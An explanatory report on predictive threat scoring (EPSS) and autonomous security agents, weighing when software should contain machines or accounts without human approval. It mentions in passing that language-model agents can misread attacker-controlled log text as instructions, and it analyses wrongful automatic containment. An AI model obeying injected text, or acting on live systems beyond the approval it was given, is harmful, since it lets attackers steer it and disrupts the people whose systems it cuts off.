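# Predictive threat systems and autonomous security agents: what they can do, how far they are deployed, and the risks of response without human approval

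## What these systems are and what it means for them to act alone

Predictive threat systems and autonomous security agents are two kinds of software that organisations use to defend their computers. A predictive threat system estimates how likely a future attack is, or which weakness, machine or account attackers will use. An autonomous security agent chooses its own steps as it investigates, contains or repairs a security problem. The main user of both is the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and handles intrusions.

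Much of the pressure to automate that team's work comes from the number of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Attackers also move faster than analysts can read alerts. Vendors and researchers therefore offer software that does more of the work, and some of it can cut off a machine or an account before anyone approves it. The risk depends first on which job the software is doing.

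### Forecasting, detecting and responding

Marketing often treats three separate jobs as one. One of them is forecasting, which concerns attacks that have not happened yet. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), for example, estimates each day the chance that someone will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. Staff use these estimates to decide which flaws to repair first, and anyone can check them after 30 days by counting how many of the flaws were exploited.

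Detection identifies attacks that are under way or already over. It relies on telemetry, the logs and signals from machines, networks and accounts. The usual tool is a log-analysis platform called a SIEM (security information and event management). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how such a platform gathers logs from across a network and compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. When something looks wrong, the platform issues an alert.

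A response action is a change made to a live system because of a suspected attack. Containment is a response action that cuts off a machine, account or address to stop an attack spreading. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats detecting, responding and recovering as separate functions.

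The separation matters because some mistakes do more harm than others. A bad forecast leads the repair team to fix the wrong flaw first, and a false alert wastes an analyst's time. A mistaken response stops somebody's work. It is called a wrongful containment when it cuts off a machine, account or address that no attacker had compromised. An excellent forecasting record doesn't show that a vendor's software should be disabling accounts.

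### One suspicious login

Suppose someone signs in with an accounts clerk's password at 3 a.m., from a country where the firm has no staff. The sign-in server logs the time, account, address and device. At this point the sign-in is only an event, which Nelson and colleagues define as any observable occurrence on a computer system, with login attempts among their examples. The log entry may never leave the server. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, and so cannot see what happens on the other two.

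If the line reaches the log-analysis platform, a rule matches it and raises an alert. An analyst, or software, then investigates whether the clerk is travelling, whether the device has appeared before, and what the session did next. Opening the payroll files would be more suspicious than reading the clerk's own mail. The investigation ends in a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. If the findings meet the organisation's criteria, it declares an incident and a response action follows, in this case probably ending the session and disabling the account.

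Human approval is a person's consent to a particular response action before the software carries it out. It belongs between the software's verdict and the action, and Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a page from a vendor of threat-detection software, places it there in most real deployments. Approval does not protect against alerts that the software wrongly dismisses. If the software wrongly concludes that the clerk is on holiday and closes the alert, there is no action to approve and the intruder stays in. Mohsin and colleagues allow software to dismiss false alarms at the middle levels of their scale, but keep analysts checking the dismissals for this sort of reason.

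Precision and recall measure how well the whole chain separates real attacks from ordinary behaviour. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the system flags. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all examined events that are attacks. Because almost every login is legitimate, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

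### Playbooks and agents

Security systems could act without a person before language models existed. A playbook is a response sequence that people write in advance and that runs when a set condition occurs. In the clerk's case, a sign-in from a new country on an unknown device might trigger a playbook that ends the session, disables the account and opens a ticket. Playbooks run on platforms called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). The same alert always triggers the same steps, so the people who write a playbook can read it beforehand and know what it will do. Playbooks can still be unsafe, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may wrongly flag regular behaviour as an incident, isolate the source and disrupt services.

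An agent has a goal and a set of tools instead of a playbook's script. It might check the clerk's calendar and close the alert if it finds a booked trip, or pull the mail logs if it doesn't. Each finding determines what it checks next. Vectra AI says that playbooks fail silently on cases their writers did not foresee, while agents attempt those cases but sometimes return wrong or unrepeatable verdicts. The company has an interest in this market, but its comparison acknowledges agents' weaknesses and fits how the two designs work.

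Choosing the next step and having the authority to act are separate things, though they are often confused. The playbook above doesn't choose its next step, yet it disables an account at 3 a.m. without anyone's consent. An agent, meanwhile, can choose how to search the logs but have authority only to write a recommendation. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?*, also from a security vendor, describes systems that separate the two by having a language model investigate while fixed code controls high-impact actions such as isolating a machine.

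The word "agent" also covers two quite different technologies. A reinforcement-learning defender learns by trial and error. Its designers describe the network as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (which machines look compromised), actions (do nothing, isolate machine 7, restore machine 7), rules for how one state leads to another, and a reward after each step. The reward is typically negative when the attacker gains ground, and often also when a defensive action interrupts work. Training adjusts a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, so as to maximise the expected total

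$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy can pick only from the listed actions, and how freely it isolates machines depends on the price its designers put on an interruption. If they price it at zero, the policy has no reason to hold back. Mohsin and colleagues add that such models need a lot of computing power, are hard to interpret and are difficult to fit into a real SOC.

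A language-model agent is built on a model already trained on a large body of text. It reads the alert, writes a query or a command, reads the result and repeats. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, contrast this with earlier agents that relied on predefined rules, and credit language models with adapting to new settings without extensive retraining. The agent can also give its reasons in words, which an analyst can challenge. But the logs it reads contain text that attackers can influence, and Xu and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent misreads untrusted content as an instruction. A reinforcement-learning defender that sees only a table of machine states can't fail this way, but it needs more practice attacks than any firm would allow on its live network, so most results about it come from simulators.

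### What each response action interrupts

*Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, distinguishes locking an account, which is temporary, from revoking its credentials, which deletes them permanently. MITRE also lists steps for reversing a response, such as unlocking an account, issuing a new credential or restoring a disk image. The six most common response actions differ considerably in how fully such steps can undo their effects.

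| Response action | What it interrupts | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | All traffic with that address, including innocent users who share it | Delete the rule; easy |
| End a session | The user's current work | The user signs in again; unsaved work may be gone |
| Disable an account | Everything that person does, plus any automated job that runs under the account | Re-enable it; easy once someone with the authority is available |
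| Isolate a machine | Nearly all its network traffic, and any service it provides to others | Release it; usually easy, with awkward exceptions |
| Restore from a clean image | The machine during the rebuild, and any changes since the image | Hard, unless staff first copied the old disk |
| Patch code | The service during a restart, and possibly its behaviour afterwards | Return to the old version, which brings the flaw back |

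According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, an isolated machine stays connected to the security service, and staff can release it from isolation at any time. But the page also says that machines behind a web proxy might not recover from isolation, and that isolating a server that hosts virtual machines cuts off all of them. Telling other machines to block a suspect router can break connections for people who were not under suspicion. Microsoft offers a script to release isolated machines that stop responding, but it works for only one machine, runs only on certain versions of Windows, and expires after three days. Microsoft restricts automatic isolation more than manual isolation, applying it only to workstations and for a limited time. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff re-enable disabled accounts from a central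 console after they finish investigating.

Restoring a machine from a compromised backup could bring the intruder back, so Nelson and colleagues advise staff to check backups for signs of compromise first. They also suggest considering in advance how long a containment measure should last, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent fix.

Reversing these actions does not undo their consequences. Releasing the clerk's laptop may take a minute, but if it was offline on the night of the payroll run, people still go unpaid in the morning. A faulty patch is worse in this respect, because restoring the old version does not correct the records that the new one wrote.

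### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues arrange these possibilities on a scale of five autonomy levels, adapted from the SAE J3016 standard for driving automation. Vectra AI says the journal *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* published the scale on 30 July 2026.

| Level | Name | What happens to the 3 a.m. login |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual operations | An analyst finds the login in the logs and disables the account by hand |
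| L1 | AI-assisted operations | Software ranks the alert as urgent and suggests disabling the account; an analyst decides and does it |
| L2 | Semi-autonomous operations | Software prepares the action and carries it out once an analyst approves |
| L3 | Conditionally autonomous operations | Software disables the account; an analyst monitors, and handles the cases it flags as uncertain |
| L4 | Fully autonomous operations | Software disables the account, begins recovery and writes the report; people audit its decisions periodically |

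The framework also gives autonomy a formula:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two $\lambda$s are weights. Human involvement is the remainder, $H = 1 - A$. With weights of 0.5 each, a complexity of 0.4, a risk of 0.8 and trust at 0.5, $A$ is 0.7, the bottom of L3. Raising trust to 0.9 increases $A$ to 0.94, well into L4, though the action is just as risky. At full trust the risk term vanishes and the formula allows complete autonomy for any task. The formula also has no separate term for reversibility. It is probably best read as a sketch of how the ideas relate, and it would make a poor rule for setting permissions.

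An autonomy level describes a type of action more than a product. In the framework's L2 example, the software needs confirmation before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts, which suggests that it can isolate an ordinary laptop without approval. Mohsin and colleagues rate blocking a known malicious address at 0.8 to 1.0 on their autonomy measure and investigating a previously unknown exploit at 0.1 to 0.3, so one SOC may operate near both ends of the scale on the same day.

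The numbers also don't carry over to other scales. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses levels from 0 to 5. Its Level 4 means high automation with significant independence, and only Level 5, which it describes as theoretical, means full autonomy. Calling a product "level 4" could therefore mean either of two rather different things. Vectra AI counts at least six competing frameworks and finds that none maps cleanly onto another.

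### Approving and supervising

For response without human approval, the most important boundary is between L2 and L3. Practitioners usually say a person who must approve each action is "in the loop", and one who watches and can intervene is "on the loop". Even careful writers use these labels inconsistently. Mohsin and colleagues title L3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe analysts who supervise, and elsewhere they call L2, where critical actions await approval, "on the loop".

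It is easier to tell whether a person is approving or supervising a response by checking what happens when nobody answers. An analyst is approving if the system leaves the clerk's account open until the analyst replies, and supervising if the system disables the account unless the analyst objects, however the product is marketed.

Human approval takes time, and may take much longer at 3 a.m. Kaspersky argues that requiring consent improves safety but defeats the main selling point of these agents, which is speed. Supervision keeps the speed, but an analyst watching an action that finishes in seconds can rarely prevent it and usually has to reverse it afterwards. Supervision therefore protects an organisation only as far as the action is reversible and somebody notices the mistake in time, so it is a reasonable arrangement for ending sessions but a weak one for wiping disks.

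### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these systems rest on several kinds of evidence, each useful for different questions. Theory can work out when acting first is worth the risk, given the error rates and the harm from acting or waiting wrongly, but it cannot supply those numbers. Forecasts allow the clearest test because anyone can compare them with later attacks, although some attacks never become known. Simulators and cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for testing attack and defence, let researchers run the same attack against many defenders. Both are usually simpler than a working company, and a wrongful containment in them does not disrupt a real business. Benchmarks give agents fixed cases with known answers, so they measure investigation and planning without putting live systems at risk.

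Vendors hold most of the records of how these systems perform on real networks, and they choose what to publish. Vectra AI, itself a vendor, writes that nearly every performance figure in this category is "vendor-claimed, vendor-commissioned, or uncited". Surveys show how much authority organisations say they have given the software, but not how well the software used it. An incident report can show that a certain harm is possible and how it happened, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the actions that went well. Laws and official guidance determine who may authorise an action and who is responsible for it, and are not evidence that the software works. Experiments on human reviewers test whether human approval is an effective safeguard. If reviewers approve most of the mistakes they are shown, requiring their approval slows the response and prevents few of those mistakes.

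## Theory: when acting without approval pays

Whether software should act before a person approves depends on how often it would be wrong and on how the harm from its mistakes compares with the harm from delay. Basic probability theory connects these quantities, and much of the disagreement about automatic response is about their values.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, put numbers on the effect of a low base rate by imagining a small network that writes a million log records a day. Intruders attack it twice a day and leave traces in ten records each time, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

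$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Here $I$ is an intrusion and $A$ is an alarm. The left-hand side is precision, $P(I)$ is the base rate, and $P(A \mid I)$ is recall. The false-alarm rate, $P(A \mid \neg I)$, is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Because nearly all events are harmless, this rate largely determines precision.

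On Axelsson's network, if a detector caught every intrusion and misjudged only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it misjudged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The share of intrusions it catches matters much less. If the first detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of its alarms that were real would fall only from 66% to 58%.

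Response actions usually interrupt machines, and the same arithmetic applies to them. A firm with 1,000 computers accumulates 100,000 machine-days in 100 days. If 10 of those machine-days involve a real attack, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, for a precision of about 9%. Software that isolated every flagged machine would stop about one intruder every ten days and wrongly cut off about one machine a day. Reaching 99% precision with the same recall would take a false-alarm rate of roughly one in a million.

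Investigating each alarm before acting can close part of that gap, because the investigation starts from a base rate of 9% instead of 0.01%. An agent that confirmed 99% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about ten true alarms and one false one, a precision of about 91%. This assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic, because an administrator's unusual maintenance work at night could easily mislead both.

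Axelsson compared his requirement with the test results then available. Several detectors raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms, but the best of those that matched known attack patterns came close to meeting it. Those results are too old to describe current products, and Axelsson acknowledged that his attack frequencies were assumptions. The formula still holds, and he expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more harmless records for each attack.

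Low precision can also make human approval less reliable. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills which suggest that people lose trust in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. An analyst who has rejected ten alarms in a row may not look closely at the eleventh.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

It can make sense to act on an alarm that is probably false. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

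The standard rule compares two expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack, $C$ the cost of a wrong action and $L$ the loss averted by not waiting. Acting at once has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and waiting has an expected cost of $pL$. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same threshold from the costs of a false positive and a false negative. For the 110 alarms above, this threshold leads to opposite decisions for a laptop and a production server. The costs are illustrative and could be in any currency.

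| | Laptop | Production server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wrong action ($C$) | 500 | 200,000 |
| Loss averted by not waiting ($L$) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Threshold for acting | about 1% | 80% |
| Loss averted by the 10 correct actions | about 500,000 | about 500,000 |
| Cost of the 100 wrong actions | 50,000 | 20,000,000 |

With these numbers, software should isolate the laptops without approval, even though ten out of eleven isolations will be mistakes. For the servers, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 40,000 before the expected benefit of acting without approval matched the expected harm.

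$L$ is easy to overestimate because it covers only the loss that immediate action prevents, which depends on how long approval takes. The laptop's figure of 50,000 might be right at 3 a.m., when nobody will answer for hours. At 3 p.m. an analyst might reply within minutes, and perhaps only one intruder in twenty would spread in that time. $L$ is then 2,500 and the threshold rises to about 17%, so the 9% alarm no longer justifies acting without approval. The rule also assumes that waiting for approval prevents a mistaken response, which is true only if the analyst catches the mistake.

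Waiting can also be useful without a reviewer, because more evidence arrives in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless.

Estimating $C$ and $L$ is harder than using them. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) scored attacks on a relative scale instead of in money, because the risk literature suggested that full monetary estimates are usually misleading. They gave an intruder's full control of a machine a damage score of 100 and a response cost of 40 to 60, so a response was worthwhile. Network probes scored 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for response, so their model only logged them. They also added a penalty for acting against legitimate activity,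 and noted that it can equal the damage from a denial-of-service attack (one that makes a system unavailable to its users) on the same machine.

Lee and colleagues multiply both damage and response costs by the importance of the target, so importance alone doesn't justify a higher threshold. If a server is ten times as important as a laptop, and both $C$ and $L$ are ten times as large, the two have the same threshold. The production server in the table has a high threshold because interrupting it costs four times as much as the delay would.

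The probability needs as much care as the costs. Ling and Sheng warn that some classifiers do not produce accurate probabilities, and a vendor's confidence score may not transfer from the data behind it to a customer's network. Elkan proves how a probability should change with the base rate. Written in terms of odds, with $b$ the old base rate and $b'$ the new one, the result is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

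Suppose a vendor trained its software on data in which half the cases were attacks, and the software gives an alert a 90% probability of being an attack. On a network where 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, the correct probability is 0.09%, assuming that attacks and harmless events otherwise look the same in both places. That is too low to justify isolating even the laptop. An organisation can partly avoid this problem by using the outcomes of its own past alerts to choose its cut-off. Ling and Sheng describe a method of this kind that only requires the scores to rank cases correctly.

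### The speed argument

Supporters of automatic response argue that intruders now spread too quickly for people to keep up, which means that $L$ has grown. Their usual evidence is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, defines as the time from an intruder's first access to movement onto another system. CrowdStrike reported that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and 27 seconds in the fastest case. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated security operations, reported an average of 34 minutes, down from 48 the year before.

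Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike concludes that "security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win." Mike McPherson of ReliaQuest describes a race that manual response "cannot win". In *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, from ReliaQuest's annual threat report, Feminella and Keyes (2026) recommend playbooks that instantly disable users or isolate machines when software detects a threat with high confidence. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) goes further and wants software to find and fix threats "without waiting for human approval at every step". Aubley runs Sevii, which sells such software, but would still have people approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems, which is roughly consistent with the cost rule.

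The argument also has support outside the industry. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a plan to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, it warned that attackers could "move at machine speed" (The Record, *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, 2026).

Without the underlying cases, outsiders cannot recalculate the two averages or see how either company decided when an intrusion began. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) notes that ReliaQuest's figures come from its customers' incidents. CrowdStrike's announcement cites the company's own intelligence and gives neither a sample size nor a method. The two averages roughly agree, since CrowdStrike's "65% increase in speed" implies about 48 minutes in 2024, the same as ReliaQuest's figure. But both companies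 sell fast response, so both benefit from figures that show attackers moving quickly.

ReliaQuest's figure for manual response is less reliable. In the announcement, the company says that manual containment takes "up to 16 hours", then gives 16 hours as the average. A year earlier, it had put the time without automation at 6.3 hours. If both figures are averages, manual containment took two and a half times as long a year later, and ReliaQuest does not explain the increase in the later announcement.

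Even if all the figures are right, they don't show that approval is the main cause of delay. The sixteen hours presumably include time the alert spends in a queue and time an analyst spends gathering evidence. Software could gather the evidence and then ask a person for a decision. If an analyst is available, a ten-minute approval is fast enough for a breakout time of 29 minutes, but not for one of 27 seconds. Neither announcement reports the share of intruders who spread before an analyst can answer, which would be more useful.

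Faster intruders raise $L$ but don't change $C$. If they doubled $L$ for the production server, its threshold would fall only from 80% to 67%. $L$ would have to reach about 2 million before isolating the server on a 9% alarm became worthwhile. Feminella and Keyes also report that some intruders, particularly those working for states, stay hidden for months. Waiting a few minutes for approval adds little to the damage these intruders do.

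### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

In September 2026 the NCSC published a more cautious argument by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with a maxim from security researcher Halvar Flake that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political.

Part of Chismon's case, as reported by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, is that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defence often has no clear sign of success. If software isolates a laptop and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one. This makes it hard to learn the accurate probabilities that the cost rule requires.

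Failure is also worse for defenders, because they act on the live systems they are trying to protect, while a failed attack may have almost no consequences for the attacker. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Some board members, he writes, would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can't complain to the attacker.

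The political part of the maxim concerns work done long before an alert. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists the NCSC's examples: finding money to replace an old server, scheduling a time when staff can install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. Heaton, whose consultancy sells advice on these matters, adds that no AI product can get a change request approved.

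Chismon suggests starting automation with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and offers reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility as factors for judging other uses. Most of these can be read as components of $C$. An action that affects one laptop and takes a minute to undo has a low $C$, while one that changes every firewall in the company has a high $C$. Predictability instead concerns how well anyone can estimate $C$ beforehand.

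Chismon's argument is stronger for patches and firewall changes, whose side effects are hard to foresee, than for isolating a laptop. A firm can make somebody answerable for laptop isolation without having that person assess each case, as it already does when a manager approves a playbook. His forecast that AI-enabled attacks will outgrow automated defence is also unproven. Martin notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

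### Shared errors and adaptive attackers

The cost rule treats each decision separately, but many organisations use the same product. ReliaQuest alone has more than 1,000 customers. Suppose that automatic containment has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of wrongly taking each of 1,000 customers' main servers offline. If the errors are independent, about one customer is affected each year. If they all come from one faulty update, no customer is affected in most years, but each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 lose their servers on the same day.

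The expected number of failures is the same, so a customer applying the rule would set the same threshold in both cases, but simultaneous failures do more harm. The vendor's support staff cannot help every customer at once, and a firm that restores its own server may find that its bank and suppliers are still offline. Each customer has little reason to consider the disruption that its choice of product adds for others. The vendor is better placed to limit that disruption, for example by releasing updates gradually or capping how many machines the software can isolate in an hour.

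The rule also treats $p$ as independent of the defence, but attackers respond to defences. Axelsson expected them to study commercial detectors and vary their methods to avoid detection. He also warned that attackers could gradually teach a system that learns normal behaviour to accept their behaviour as normal. A detector's measured recall may therefore fall after customers start to rely on it. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who overwhelm a detector until it misses the real intrusion. They also note that a response team flooded with reports may have to raise its thresholds and let real attacks through.

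Replacing the team with software removes the fatigue, but if containment can do as much damage as a denial-of-service attack, an attacker who learned what triggers it could try to make the software cause the outage. The false alarms would then cluster on the machines where $C$ is highest, because an attacker would most like to disconnect those, and the firm could no longer treat them as random errors at a rate it had measured in advance. A cap on automatic isolations limits this damage too, but an intruder who used up the cap with false alarms would leave the software unable to contain the real attack without a person's help.

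## Forecasts checked against later attacks

Forecasts about software flaws are much easier to check than response actions, because each flaw has a public ID, each forecast has a date, and sensors on many networks record later attempts to exploit the flaw. EPSS is therefore a good test of how accurate a predictive threat system can be.

### How EPSS makes a forecast

Each flaw on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has a public identifier, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each one a probability between 0 and 1. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, distributes these daily scores for free. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the company generates the scores and offers hourly updates to its own customers.

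*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3, which used 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, the software's maker, the words in its description, how often people mentioned it on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. Published exploit code influenced the scores more than any other group of facts.

The model learned from records of real attacks how these facts relate to later attempts to exploit a flaw. Four organisations supplied data from sensors that recognise known attack patterns. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors produced 6.4 million observations, each pairing a flaw with a day on which somebody tried to exploit it. Training built a series of decision trees, each reducing the errors of the earlier ones. The finished model uses the current facts about a flaw to estimate the chance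 that a sensor will record an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. The developers chose 30 days because many organisations install patches about once a month.

EPSS counts an attempted attack as exploitation even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. CERT/CC (2022), a security centre that helped to develop a rival method, argued that "exploited in the wild" was therefore a misleading description of what EPSS predicts. It pointed out that only about 10% of CVE entries had a matching sensor pattern, so the sensors could not have recorded attacks on the rest. It also suspected that the sensors were mostly in ordinary office networks, and found that EPSS gave low scores to flaws in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to be using. These criticisms concerned version 2. Version 4 added records of malware and detections on individual machines, according to Empirical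 Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which should have narrowed the gap. Organisations with unusual equipment still have reason to check the scores against their own experience.

### Severity, likelihood and known attacks

Many organisations instead rank flaws by their Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) base score, which runs from 0 to 10 and measures severity, meaning how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. It does not estimate how likely an attack is. Many severe flaws attract no attacks, so a team that works by severity makes many unnecessary repairs. In Empirical Security's comparison, a team that repaired every flaw rated 7 or higher would repair about half of all scored flaws and cover 75% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days. With EPSS, the team could cover roughly the same share by repairing 6% of flaws. These figures come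 from EPSS's developer and were measured on the kind of sensor data that EPSS learns from.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a record of past exploitation, since November 2021. The agency adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence of active exploitation. In December 2022, sensors recorded exploitation attempts against almost 8,000 flaws, and Jacobs and colleagues found that KEV contained only 5.9% of them. EPSS uses a flaw's presence in KEV as one of its inputs.

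A flaw can be in KEV and have a low EPSS score without either being wrong. CERT/CC suggests that attackers may use different methods against US government agencies than against the customers whose sensors supply data to EPSS.

### What the version 5 score measures

FIRST has published EPSS version 5 since 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one would score 1. The announcement does not name the measure, but its description matches the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used for version 3.

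A common way to calculate this area is to rank all flaws from the highest forecast to the lowest and go down the list. At each flaw that attackers did exploit, one works out the precision so far, and then takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{k_i}$$

Here $P$ is the number of exploited flaws and $k_i$ is the position of the $i$-th exploited flaw in the list. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws out of four. A model that ranked those two first and fourth would score $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$, while one that ranked them third and fourth would score 0.42. A random ranking scores about the base rate, so the figure of 0.025 implies that attackers exploited about one flaw in 40.

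This score depends only on the order in which the forecasts rank the flaws. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, so it can't show whether flaws with a forecast of 10% are attacked 10% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues tested that separately for version 3. Their plot of forecasts against outcomes lay close to the ideal line, and the average squared error was 0.0162, which they call very low. That is clearly better than the error of about 0.04 that would result from forecasting 4% for every flaw, but it is low partly because attackers exploited only about 4% of flaws that month.

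The measure also gives equal weight to predicting that old attacks will continue and predicting new ones. Sensors had recorded attempts against 12,243 flaws over six and a half years, and against almost 8,000 in December 2022 alone. Attackers had almost certainly been targeting many of that month's flaws for some time. Predicting which old flaws will remain popular helps a team with a backlog of patches, but it is easier than giving early warning of new attacks.

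Scores from different months are not comparable either. Version 3's score of 0.78 in December 2022 doesn't mean it is better than version 5, because the list of flaws and the sensor data have both changed since. Comparing versions 4 and 5 is fairer because both ranked the same flaws on the same day. But that comparison covers only one day's forecasts and comes from a company that sells support for the product.

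A new version of the model can also change a forecast without any change in attackers' behaviour. cvelogic's page *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 came into use. An organisation that starts urgent repairs at a fixed score should probably review its threshold whenever the model changes.

### Two scores tested on the same flaws

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder test at the University of Milan. They studied one group of flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and another published in the first three months of 2026. They used archived records to reconstruct each flaw's EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They removed flaws that were already in KEV, selected the top 5% by each score, and counted how many of those entered KEV in the following 180 days. All the EPSS scores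 came from version 4, because version 5 appeared after the last scoring date.

The researchers measured recall and precision, which they call yield, against these later KEV entries.

| | 2025 group | Early 2026 group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws considered | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected (5%) | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| EPSS: entries caught | 16 | 3 |
| EPSS: recall and yield | 40.0%, 0.83% | 27.3%, 0.40% |
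| CVSS: entries caught | 5 | 4 |
| CVSS: recall and yield | 12.5%, 0.26% | 36.4%, 0.53% |
| Entries on neither list | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% of the 2025 group would have included two later KEV entries on average, so EPSS did eight times better than chance. But only 0.83% of the flaws it selected entered KEV, so a team would have examined about 120 flaws for each one that did. The yield was low mostly because only about one flaw in 1,000 entered KEV during the period. More than half of the later entries were on neither list.

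CVSS's apparent narrow win in the early 2026 result depends on how the researchers broke ties. CVSS scores have one decimal place, so there are at most 101 possible values, and thousands of flaws share a score of 9.8. In the 2026 group, 169 flaws scored above 9.8 and 1,434 were tied at it. The researchers filled the remaining 589 places on the CVSS list with the tied flaws that were published earliest.

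Other choices would have been just as faithful to the score. If $a$ is the number of later KEV entries above the tie, $T$ the number of tied flaws, $q$ the number of later entries among them and $r$ the places left, then the fewest and most entries that the list could catch are

$$a + \max\{0,\; r-(T-q)\} \quad\text{and}\quad a + \min\{r,\; q\}$$

Here $a = 1$ and $q = 4$, so CVSS could have caught between one and five entries. Choosing among the tied flaws at random would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than the three that EPSS caught. In the 2025 group, the CVSS range was three to nine, and EPSS caught more than that however the ties were broken. EPSS has few ties, and they did not affect its totals in either group.

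The evidence for EPSS is therefore reasonably good for 2025 and inconclusive for early 2026. In 2025, 17 entries appeared on only one of the two lists, and 14 of those were on the EPSS list. In 2026, only three entries appeared on just one list. EPSS also led in 2025 when the researchers made the lists seven days after publication instead of 30. Its list then included 23 of 60 entries, and the CVSS list included 14.

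KEV is an imperfect outcome for this test. Attackers may exploit flaws that KEV doesn't list, so some of the selected flaws counted as misses may have been good choices. KEV entries are dated by when officials listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. EPSS forecasts whether sensors will detect exploitation within 30 days, while Martinuz and Ceravolo counted KEV listings over 180 days. The study shows how useful the scores were for anticipating KEV listings, but it can't show whether a forecast of 10% was accurate.

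### Why the scores disagree

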